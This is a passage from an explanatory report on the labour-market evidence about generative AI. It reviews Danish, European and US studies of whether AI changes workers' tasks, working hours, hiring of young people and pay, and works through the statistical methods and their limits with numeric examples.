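Total employment in Denmark was barely affected, because the shrinking firms employ few people. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, takes this to mean that people these firms would have hired found jobs elsewhere. Employment did fall in industries exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to adoption.

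Other Danish research suggests that average pay may hide losses for some workers. A research brief from Aarhus University, *AI og effekten på jobs kompetencekrav og løn*, links AI to lower pay for people who stayed in the same job while its content changed a lot. On average, pay also fell in knowledge-intensive services, such as auditing and programming, and rose for workers with less education. These results are based on exposure to AI rather than actual use, but they fit Freund and Mann's account of pay in jobs that change but survive.

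The Danish evidence from 2024 and 2025 is consistent with tasks changing first, hiring next and pay later or not at all. But the chatbot survey covers tasks and the central bank study covers hiring, and nobody has yet followed both at the same firms. It is therefore unclear whether staff at the small firms that now hire less had already rearranged their work.

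## Does using AI change a job's tasks, or do changing jobs take up AI?

Some Danish workers said chatbots had given them new tasks. But people whose jobs are already changing have more reason to try a chatbot, perhaps because they have new things to learn or their employer is bringing in other software. AI users would then report more changes in their work than non-users even if AI had no effect, a problem economists call selection.

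Suppose a company has 100 workers and is reorganising the departments where 50 of them work. In those departments, 60% of workers have new tasks and 20 of the 50 use AI. In the other departments, 20% have new tasks and 5 of the 50 use AI. AI does not change anyone's tasks. Even so, 52% of the AI users have new tasks, compared with 36% of the non-users.

Comparing people in the same occupation doesn't solve the problem, because whatever leads one accountant to use AI and another to avoid it may also affect their tasks. Such differences are common. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations, and even for most individual tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI. According to Equitable Growth's research summary of the same title, they surveyed nearly 14,000 Americans between August 2025 and May 2026, showing each person the ten most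 important tasks in their occupation and asking which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with.

Researchers can avoid selection by giving AI to randomly chosen workers or by finding differences in AI use that are unrelated to changes in the workers' jobs.

### AI users in 35 countries

Henseke took the second approach with the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 people in 35 countries. In the survey, 12% of workers said they used AI. Workers were also asked to what extent technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. At least some removal was reported by 24%, and at least some creation by 34%.

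Among people who worked with computers, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that technology had removed tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created tasks. This comparison adjusts for occupation, industry, country, education and use of other digital tools, but it can't adjust for whether an employer was reorganising.

The survey found that, within the same occupation, exposure to AI was more likely to lead to use among workers who had a say in their organisation's decisions. Those workers may also have more opportunity to change their own tasks, with or without AI.

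### An instrument made from exposure and national AI use

Like Hampole and colleagues, Henseke used an instrument to find such differences. Henseke's "shift-share" instrument multiplies a national trend by how strongly each occupation should respond to it.

Henseke sorted computer users into 344 groups by broad occupation and country, such as professionals in Norway. Henseke then predicted each group's AI use by multiplying its occupation's exposure to AI by average AI use in the rest of the country. That average excludes the group itself because changes in the group's jobs might have raised its AI use.

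The next step removes anything that affects an occupation equally in every country, or every occupation equally in one country. The remaining variation is used to test whether exposed occupations use more AI, and report more changes in their tasks, in countries where AI is popular. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation.

| | Country with high AI use | Country with low AI use |
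|---|---|---|
| AI use in the rest of the country | 20% | 5% |
| Predicted score, professionals (exposure 0.6) | 12 | 3 |
| Predicted score, sales staff (exposure 0.1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Actual AI use, professionals | 32% | 10% |
| Actual AI use, sales staff | 4% | 2% |
| New tasks, professionals | 50% | 42% |
| New tasks, sales staff | 24% | 18% |

The gap in AI use between professionals and sales staff is 28 points in the first country and 8 in the second, a difference of 20. The gap in new tasks is 26 points in the first and 24 in the second, a difference of 2. The estimated effect of AI is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, meaning that 100 more AI users would lead to 10 more people with new tasks.

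The calculation is valid only if nothing else makes exposed occupations change faster in countries where AI is popular. Remote work could be such a cause, since it also spread most among office workers in highly digital countries.

### A null result with wide margins

With the instrument, Henseke estimates an effect of −0.251 on task removal, with a standard error of 0.134, and an effect of 0.100 on task creation, with a standard error of 0.164. The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

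task removal: −0.251 ± 1.96 × 0.134 = −0.51 to 0.01

task creation: 0.100 ± 1.96 × 0.164 = −0.22 to 0.42

The table compares these with estimates from simpler methods. The intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Effect on task removal | Effect on task creation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare individual users and non-users | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |
| Compare groups, no adjustment | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
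| Adjust for occupation | 0.03 (−0.25 to 0.32) | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) |
| Adjust for occupation and country | 0.03 (−0.14 to 0.21) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.39) |
| Use the instrument as well | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.01) | 0.10 (−0.22 to 0.42) |

Both intervals estimated with the instrument include zero, so Henseke reports no detectable effect. But the interval for task creation also includes 0.205, the estimate without the instrument. At the top of that interval, 42 of every 100 additional AI users would have new tasks, a very large effect. The estimate with the instrument is almost exactly the 10-point gap between individual users and non-users. It therefore gives no reason to think selection explains the gap, but it is too imprecise to show that AI does.

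The result for task removal is more informative. The top of the interval is 1 point, far below the 13-point gap between users and non-users, so if the instrument is valid, selection accounts for most or all of that gap. However, most of the interval is negative, and it would be odd if using AI made people less likely to lose tasks to technology. This could be chance, or the instrument could reflect something besides AI.

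The instrument predicted AI use less well once Henseke adjusted for how many people worked from home, which suggests that it partly reflects digitalisation in general. Henseke argues that any remaining bias would push the estimates up, so the true effects would be smaller. That isn't certain, because highly digital countries may have moved office work onto computers years earlier, and workers there may no longer think of the old tasks as removed.

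The survey questions were also imprecise. They asked about the effects of technology in general, so a new booking system would count. Since 34% of workers reported new tasks and only 12% used AI, at least 22% of all workers reported new tasks but didn't use AI. Workers also counted as AI users whether they used it daily or once a month.

### A randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) avoided the selection problem by assigning access to an AI assistant at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms enrolled 7,137 workers in the experiment, and about half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Each firm kept the two groups separate for six months, and the software recorded how long people spent on email, video meetings and documents.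 Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Workers offered Copilot didn't have to use it, and on average they used it in 41% of weeks. The table shows results for everyone offered Copilot and estimates for regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks.

| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change, everyone offered Copilot | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
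| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours (included above) | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Writing in Word (people who regularly used it) | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The changes in meetings and Word are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate of 3.6 hours saved by regular users is probably too high, because it is calculated as if only they saved time, and lighter users probably saved some too. The paper's latest version, from November 2025, gives a headline figure of two hours a week.

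Dillon and colleagues found no change in how many tasks workers did or in the mix of those tasks. Workers answered about as many email conversations as before, attended similar meetings and took charge of about as many documents. These results are more precise than the survey's. Across everyone offered Copilot, the 95% intervals rule out increases of more than about 10 minutes a week in meetings or about 10% in documents completed.

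Still, the trial shows that AI changed how people divided their time, cutting the hours they spent on email from 11.7 to 10.4. Only about 18 minutes of the saving came from evenings and weekends. People didn't spend the other hour in meetings or Word. They may have spent it on clients, spreadsheets, phone calls or breaks, but the researchers recorded none of these, so the trial can't show which task, if any, took up the saved time.

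The size of the saving depends on how the researchers measured email time, which they counted in sessions that included gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer, more concentrated blocks, so part of the saving may be time between messages rather than time spent reading or writing them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon, covers 56 firms and reports a saving of only half an hour a week on reading email.

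Dillon and colleagues suggest that time spent on email changed and time in meetings didn't because workers can handle their inbox differently on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Results were similar for workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot, but even for them, only 37% of close colleagues had access. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole team gets the tool.

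Use also varied by firm. Workers with Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work patterns did, perhaps because some firms offered training.

### Coding and project management on GitHub

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examined a tool that people use for their main task instead of a side task like email. The tool was GitHub Copilot, a separate product that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Maintainers of popular projects there often complain that they spend too little time writing code and too much dealing with requests.

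When GitHub launched Copilot to the public in June 2022, it gave free access to maintainers whose projects placed high enough in an internal ranking. Most other people had to pay $10 a month after a trial period. GitHub kept the ranking and the cut-off secret, so developers just inside the cut-off should have been much like those just outside. Economists can therefore use a method called regression discontinuity, which treats any sudden difference between the two groups as evidence of what free access did.

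Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Free access to Copilot raised coding from about 44% to 49% of a developer's recorded actions and lowered project management from about 40% to 30%. Coding includes uploading new code, and project management includes sorting bug reports and reviewing other people's contributions. Developers with free access also worked with fewer people. The researchers conclude that developers were asking Copilot for help that they used to get from one another.

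The study counted actions, not hours. Suppose a developer records 44 coding actions, 40 project management actions and 16 others. If Copilot then lets the developer complete 55 coding actions in the same time, coding rises to 49.5% of the total and project management falls to 36%, even though the developer spends as much time on each as before. That would account for the whole rise in coding and 4 points of the 10-point fall in project management. Hoffmann and colleagues say the results also hold for the number of actions, so this can't be the full explanation, but those counts don't measure time either. *Beyond Productivity*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, said more research on time spent on tasks was planned.

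The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who had ever used Copilot by only about 6 points, from 10% to 16%. If all 16% had started with an average amount of project management and stopped doing it entirely, the average would have fallen by 6.4 points (0.16 × 40), less than the estimated 10. Either Copilot users had been doing much more project management than most, or some other difference at the cut-off contributed.

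The researchers also saw only public projects. At least 45% of Copilot use came in weeks when the developer did no public work, so some of the apparent change might reflect developers moving work between public and private projects. The effects peaked about nine months after the launch and then shrank, which fits with GitHub reviewing who qualified after a year.

AI may reduce coordination work for one developer while increasing it for the project as a whole. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), by Song and colleagues, studied GitHub Copilot's effect on whole projects. It found 5.9% more code contributions but 8% more time spent on coordination, according to *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026). Someone still has to discuss and combine the additional code. A study of individual developers could count time as saved even if the work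 had only moved to a colleague.

### Do people work longer?

Workers might also respond to AI by changing how long they work. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can now do ten hours' work in two. The programmer could stop after two hours and earn as much as before, but now earns five times as much per hour, which is a reason to keep working. Economic theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

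Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *AI and the Extended Workday* using the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did the previous day. Their main sample has about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology industry. They measured exposure to AI by having a language model compare each occupation's tasks with AI patents.

After ChatGPT's launch, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, with a difference of 3.75 hours of work a week between the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because AI makes each hour of work more productive, helps employers monitor staff, and brings workers too little of the gain to afford more time off.

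A change that large in about a year is unlikely to come from AI use alone. Henseke cites work by Bick and colleagues showing that nearly half of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations used AI in 2024, compared with one in eight in personal services. Even with that gap of about 37.5 percentage points, each user would have to work about 10 more hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours (3.75 ÷ 0.375).

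The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI. Each person describes only one day, so researchers can't compare the same worker before and after. The sample also includes unemployed people who reported an occupation, so average hours can rise when more people have jobs, even if nobody works longer. Employment and working patterns were still changing after the pandemic, and office jobs exposed to AI may have changed differently from other jobs.

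The more direct evidence doesn't show longer hours. In the Microsoft trial, workers with Copilot spent less time on email outside working hours, and in Denmark hours didn't change measurably. Harford describes technology workers who felt far more productive with AI but took on more work, kept longer hours and felt stretched. These were a few enthusiastic users with no comparison group, so long hours may be a problem for people like them without being typical.

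### Why did Danish workers report new tasks?

In the Danish survey, 8% to 18% of chatbot users reported new tasks, depending on how much their employer promoted chatbots. This seems to conflict with the European survey and the Microsoft trial, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the difference.

| Study | What it measured | Who had AI | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' reports of new tasks from chatbots | Individuals, often encouraged by their employer | One survey, from November 2024 |
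| Henseke | Workers' reports of tasks removed or created by any technology | Anyone who used it at work | One survey, mostly early 2024 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Recorded time on email, meetings and documents | Randomly chosen individuals, few of their colleagues | Six months per firm, 2023–24 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Recorded actions in public software projects | Individual maintainers | Two years, 2022–24 |
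| Jiang and colleagues | Hours of work and leisure in one-day diaries | Not recorded | 2004–23, with about a year after ChatGPT |

The European survey may not conflict with the Danish findings. If AI gave new tasks to 8% to 18% of users, Henseke's estimate for task creation should be about 0.08 to 0.18. The actual estimate is 0.10, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.42, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as large as the Danish one.

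The Microsoft trial could have missed it too. Suppose 18% of the workers offered Copilot had each spent an extra hour a week on new tasks in Word. Average time in Word among everyone offered Copilot would have risen by about 11 minutes a week, just within the trial's margin of error of about 12 minutes. The trial also recorded which program people were using, but not what they were doing in it. Half an hour spent correcting an AI draft would have counted the same as half an hour spent writing one. Checking of this kind was a common new task in the Danish survey.

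The Danish figures could also be too high, because they rely on workers' own judgement of what chatbots had changed. Someone who got a chatbot and a new project in the same month might attribute the project to the chatbot. Enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to fully explain the link between employers' encouragement and new tasks, since the link held up when the researchers used colleagues' reports. But employers that promote chatbots may also be changing jobs in other ways.

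Whether AI changes a job's tasks may depend more on the employer than on the software. In Denmark, new tasks were most common where employers did most to promote chatbots. In the Microsoft trial, firms gave licences to scattered individuals, and according to Dillon and colleagues, almost no company at the time had a plan for reorganising work around AI. A worker can clear an inbox faster alone, but usually needs a manager's agreement to take over a colleague's report or drop a weekly meeting. To test whether employers matter more, researchers would have to give AI to some whole teams and not others, then record how everyone spends their time.

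## Why might tasks change before employment statistics do?

Employment statistics usually count jobs, hours and pay, not the time people spend on each task, so they can miss changes within jobs. AI's effect on employment might also be too small to detect, because many workers don't use it and those who do save little time. Or firms might still be training staff and reorganising, and the larger effects might come later. The first two explanations are reasons a change would be hard to see whenever it happened, and only the third is a reason for jobs to change later than tasks.

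### What jobs, hours and pay leave out

Suppose an office employs 50 clerks, who spend 60% of their time on routine tasks, and 50 managers, who spend 20%. Routine tasks take up 40% of all working time. Ten years later the office has 45 clerks and 55 managers, and the clerks spend only 40% of their time on routine tasks, so the overall share has fallen to 29%. The change in staff numbers accounts for 2 points of that 11-point fall. The other 9 points come from the change in the clerks' work, which headcounts alone would not show.

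The American shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998 happened mostly within occupations, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. This finding shows where the change happened but not when, and some occupations grew while others shrank over the same period, so it isn't evidence that tasks changed before employment did.

Pay can also stay the same while tasks change. In Gans's model of job boundaries, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. If AI took over an accountant's filing but not the tax advice, the accountant would spend less time on filing and earn the same wage.

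Recorded hours are a poor guide to how much people work if they do some of it unpaid. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who choose to spend extra time on tasks they enjoy. For example, two designers might each be paid for 36 hours a week, including 12 hours of sketching, but one likes sketching and does 4 more hours of it unpaid. Their payroll entries are identical, but that designer works 40 hours and spends 40% of them sketching, while the other works 36 and spends a third of them sketching.

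Gans shows that this can happen even if both jobs use the same AI to automate the same tasks. An employer that sets only a minimum time for each task can't stop the second designer from sketching more, so it has an extra reason to automate sketching. If it automated sketching, the four unpaid hours could disappear while recorded hours stayed the same. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how common such jobs are.

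### A small effect spread over many workers

Suppose half of all workers use AI, each user saves 3% of their working time, and employers turn a fifth of that saving into fewer jobs or shorter hours. The total fall in labour is

0.5 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The share of users and the time saved are realistic, but the one-fifth is a guess. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, and Danish chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their time in late 2024. A 0.3% reduction would shorten a 40-hour week by about 7 minutes if it all came from hours, or remove three jobs for every thousand workers if it all came from jobs.

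The US government's monthly labour force survey, the Current Population Survey, would probably miss a change this small. Figures in the paper by Bick and colleagues imply that it covers about 53,000 people aged 18 to 64 each month, of whom 74% have jobs. If these people were a simple random sample, the change in the employment rate between two separate months would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.53 percentage points, or 0.7% of employment, which is more than twice the fall in the example. Averaging over many months narrows the margin, but other causes, such as recessions and retirements, can easily change employment by more than 0.3%.

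The Danish chatbot study compared users with non-users, so the relevant figure is the fall among users, which is 0.6% (3% × 0.2). The study could rule out only effects on pay of more than 2%, so it could not rule out a fall this small either. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Workers who use AI | Time each user saves | Share of saving that becomes less labour | Fall in labour among users | Fall in total labour |
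|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

Wider use raises the total effect but not the gap between users and non-users, so it wouldn't make the effect easier to detect in a study like the Danish one. In the last row, the effect is large enough to detect with either method.

A job loss that is small on average can also be large for one group. If the whole 0.3% fell on occupations that employ 5% of workers, those occupations would lose 6% of their jobs. Even that loss would be hard to detect in the monthly survey. It interviews only about 2,000 people in a group of that size, so the margin of error for a change in the group's employment is also about 6%. Researchers can detect much smaller changes in payroll records that cover millions of workers.

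### Spending first, gains later

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why a new technology can seem useless at first. Firms have to train staff, redesign work and develop new processes before they get much out of it. National accounts mostly don't count these investments as output, so measured productivity looks too low while firms are making them and grows too fast once they pay off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a letter J.

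Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the first year, four of them work full time on training and on redesigning jobs around AI. The firm makes 96 units, so its measured productivity falls by 4%. In the second year, all 100 work in production and make 108 units, so measured productivity rises by 12.5%. If the training and redesign were counted as output worth four units, productivity would be unchanged in the first year and rise by 8% in the second.

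After adjusting US data for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve is a theory about productivity, but it also implies that tasks can change before jobs disappear. In the first year, the firm in the example needs all its workers and would have to hire four more to keep making 100 units. In the second year, if customers still want only 100 units, it needs 93 workers, so jobs would disappear a year after tasks changed. If customers buy all 108 units, no jobs disappear, so the J-curve predicts that output will rise later, but not necessarily that jobs will be lost.

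### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee. The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years.

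| Average effect of AI | Employment, past 3 years | Productivity, past 3 years | Employment, next 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | About 0 | +0.3% | −0.7% | +1.4% |
| United States | −0.1% | +0.2% to +0.3% | −1.2% | +2.3% |
| United Kingdom | −0.1% | +0.2% to +0.3% | −1.4% | +1.9% |

Executives expected output to rise by 0.8%, which is too little to keep everyone employed if productivity rises by 1.4%. The expected fall in employment would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. By contrast, American workers in a separate survey expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

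The averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%. A firm that had lost 0.3% of its jobs to AI might well have answered "no impact". The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, and any jobs that arise because people spend the gains elsewhere.

The forecasts deserve some trust because these executives' past forecasts of their own firms' growth were informative, though too extreme. In about 40,700 earlier forecasts, firms that expected employment to grow 10 points faster than at other firms saw it grow about 5 points faster. Those forecasts covered total employment over one year, which is easier to predict than AI's effect on employment over three years.

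UK firms in the Bank of England's business survey now report a larger gain, estimating that AI has raised productivity by about 0.5% over three years (Heaton 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*).

Small gains so far and larger ones expected later fit the J-curve, but they would also fit a simpler explanation in which AI improves and more people use it, with no hidden investment. A survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) provides evidence for both views. Executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed, which the researchers attribute to a delay before the gains reach revenue. But most firms' use of AI was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions, and the typical firm had added little capital per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology.

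A J-curve is still possible without new capital, since training and reorganisation need little equipment. But a firm that has only bought some chatbot licences has made no large investment that could pay off later, so the small effects it sees now may not grow.

### Asking workers about each task

Researchers have to measure tasks directly to find out whether they are changing. The American survey by Bick and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far for generative AI. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only about one occupation in six has a rate above 70%. Two in five individual tasks have a rate above 20%, and none reaches 70%.

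Generative AI use was highest, at 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and close to zero for tasks such as driving trucks and preparing treatment areas for patients. Some of the figures are very rough, because the researchers included tasks and occupations with as few as 20 responses. For example, they report that 61% of construction equipment operators use generative AI at work, a figure that would have a margin of error of about 21 points if it came from only 20 responses.

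Which task someone is doing explains 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44%. Employment figures for an occupation therefore average over heavy users and people who never use AI, which further dilutes any effect.

The dilution may lessen as people gain experience. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Part of that gap could be because keen people start earlier. Among workers who use AI for their jobs, time spent using it has not grown since late 2024.

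The survey shows where people use AI, but that doesn't establish that their tasks have changed. Bick and colleagues also recorded which tasks people do, and the mix was almost the same in every wave from August 2025 to May 2026, with correlations of about 0.98. They present this as a sign that the survey is reliable, but it also means the survey found no sign of a rapid change in tasks over those nine months. It could easily have missed one, because people could choose only from a fixed list for their occupation, which would leave out new tasks such as checking an AI's work. The mix also reflects only whether someone does a task, not how long they spend on it.

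### Chat logs and estimates of time

AI companies have another source of data, the conversations people have with their chatbots. Unlike surveys, these logs don't depend on memory. But the number of chats about a task is a product of several things:

chats = workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose that out of 1,000 workers, 400 write reports and 10% of them use AI for it, and each of these users has one chat a week. Another 50 write code and 60% of them use AI for it, and each of these users has five chats a week. More people use AI for reports (40) than for code (30), but a week's logs contain 150 chats about code and only 40 about reports.

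Bick and colleagues compared each task's share of all AI use in their survey with its share in logs from three companies. The correlation with the survey was 0.11 for OpenAI's logs, 0.34 for Anthropic's and 0.10 for Microsoft's. Correlations between the companies' logs were also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

Much of the disagreement comes from how software sorts chats into tasks. It classified 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that have editing on their official task list. Far more people edit as part of another task. A lawyer's editing, for example, falls under the official task of drafting legal documents. The software usually has the text of a chat but not the user's occupation, so it applies the generic label. Studies that use chat logs to estimate which occupations use AI may therefore attribute some of that use to the wrong occupations.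 Demirer and colleagues' test of AI chains, which relied on conversations with Claude, could have the same problem.

Neither surveys of AI use nor chat logs show how much of the week a task takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate this for nearly 18,000 tasks by multiplying how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys of workers. No public data exist on how long each task takes, so the researchers used a language model to compare tasks in pairs by duration, then looked for durations that fit those rankings and add up to a normal working day.

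Ranking tasks by how long they take doesn't determine how much of the day each one fills. Suppose a worker answers five enquiries, holds two meetings and writes one report in an eight-hour day, and that a report takes longer than a meeting and a meeting longer than an enquiry. Half an hour per enquiry, one hour per meeting and three and a half hours for the report fit these facts, and the report then takes 44% of the day. But 12 minutes per enquiry, 30 minutes per meeting and six hours for the report also fit, and the report then takes 75%. Adding more tasks adds more rankings, which narrows the range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also examined how much the possible answers vary and collected data from workers in several occupations to check their estimates. But the estimates describe a typical day in each occupation, so they can't show whether AI has changed it.

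### Does task change come first?

Evidence from a single date that tasks have changed and jobs have not doesn't show that job losses will follow. For example, workers in three offices might say in 2026 that AI has changed their tasks and that nobody has been laid off. The first office is winning new customers and will never cut jobs. The second has more staff than it needs and will shrink in 2027 as people leave. The third stopped hiring in 2025, before anyone there used AI, and its staff took up AI to cover for colleagues who left. A 2026 survey could get the same answers from all three, even though the third office lost jobs before its tasks changed.

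Dilution can also make tasks appear to change before jobs are lost, even when both begin together. Suppose AI starts to change tasks and reduce jobs in the same month, and employment falls by 0.1% a year. A survey of a few thousand workers could detect the new tasks within a year. But if a comparison between two months of the labour force survey has a margin of error of 0.7%, it would be seven years before the job losses were large enough to detect.

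Hiring could also fall before tasks change, because a firm can leave a post vacant as soon as it expects AI to do some of the work, while dividing that work differently among the remaining staff takes longer. Hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen in some countries, and small Danish firms that adopted AI early have hired less. Yotzov and colleagues asked UK firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce how this would happen. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. Only a small part of the UK sample got this question, and the answers are plans, which may change if AI turns out better or worse than the firms expect.

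## Are employers already cutting jobs for young workers?

In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen since late 2022 in jobs exposed to AI and grown in other jobs. The decline has come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing them. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

### American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, then compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

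Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been about 110, so the shortfall is 21 ÷ 110, or about 19%. About half of the shortfall is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that exposed jobs missed.

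Older workers show no such gap. Employment among 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the workforce, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs, so their shortfall is only about 1% of all jobs at these firms.

The August 2025 version of the study reported a 13% relative decline, and a later version reported 16%. Both estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms, unlike the current 19%, so comparing them with it exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

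### Fewer hires

A firm can shrink its young workforce without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer young people as its current ones get older. Suppose it employs 40 people aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and hires ten 22-year-olds a year to replace the ten who turn 26. If it hires eight a year instead, it will have 32 young workers after four years, a fall of 20%.

The ADP records fit this pattern. Since 2022, hiring and separations (people leaving, whether they resign or lose the job) have become less common at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so separations can't explain the employment gap between the two groups of jobs. However, a gap in hiring between them opened after 2022.

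Base pay grew at similar rates in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear link to exposure. The study's records leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut these without it showing in the data.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish handing a task over to the AI from working on it together. In occupations where the share of handed-over work was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use had no clear link to young people's employment and a small positive link to employment of workers over 40. Chat logs don't reliably show who does which task, but interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce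 this pattern.

Hiring has changed similarly in France. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations fell too. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

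In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in November 2026. In the euro area, employment growth among young workers has also turned negative in recent quarters, though it has picked up for people aged 25 to 29 (ECB, 2026). The euro area figures don't separate jobs exposed to AI from others.

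### Did the firms that adopted AI make the cuts?

If AI reduced junior hiring, the reduction should be larger at firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 3.7% of firms had done so, and these firms accounted for 16% of employment.

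Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% relative to those firms over six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Within the adopting firms, junior employment also fell by about 7% in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones.

Again, the fall came from reduced hiring, since fewer juniors left than before. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter and call this an 80% reduction. That percentage is misleading because it appears to be based on average junior hiring across all firms, about five a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is closer to a 25% reduction in their junior hiring.

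The result is surprising because, in experiments, AI usually helps inexperienced workers most, which might make juniors more attractive to employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation is that AI makes juniors better at a given task but also takes over many of their tasks. If, for example, AI takes over half of a junior's work and makes the junior 20% faster at the rest, a firm that needed ten juniors now needs 10 × 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about four, for the same output. The other six keep their jobs only if the firm expands or juniors take over work from seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked job advertisements for signs that work was moving from seniors to juniors and found none.

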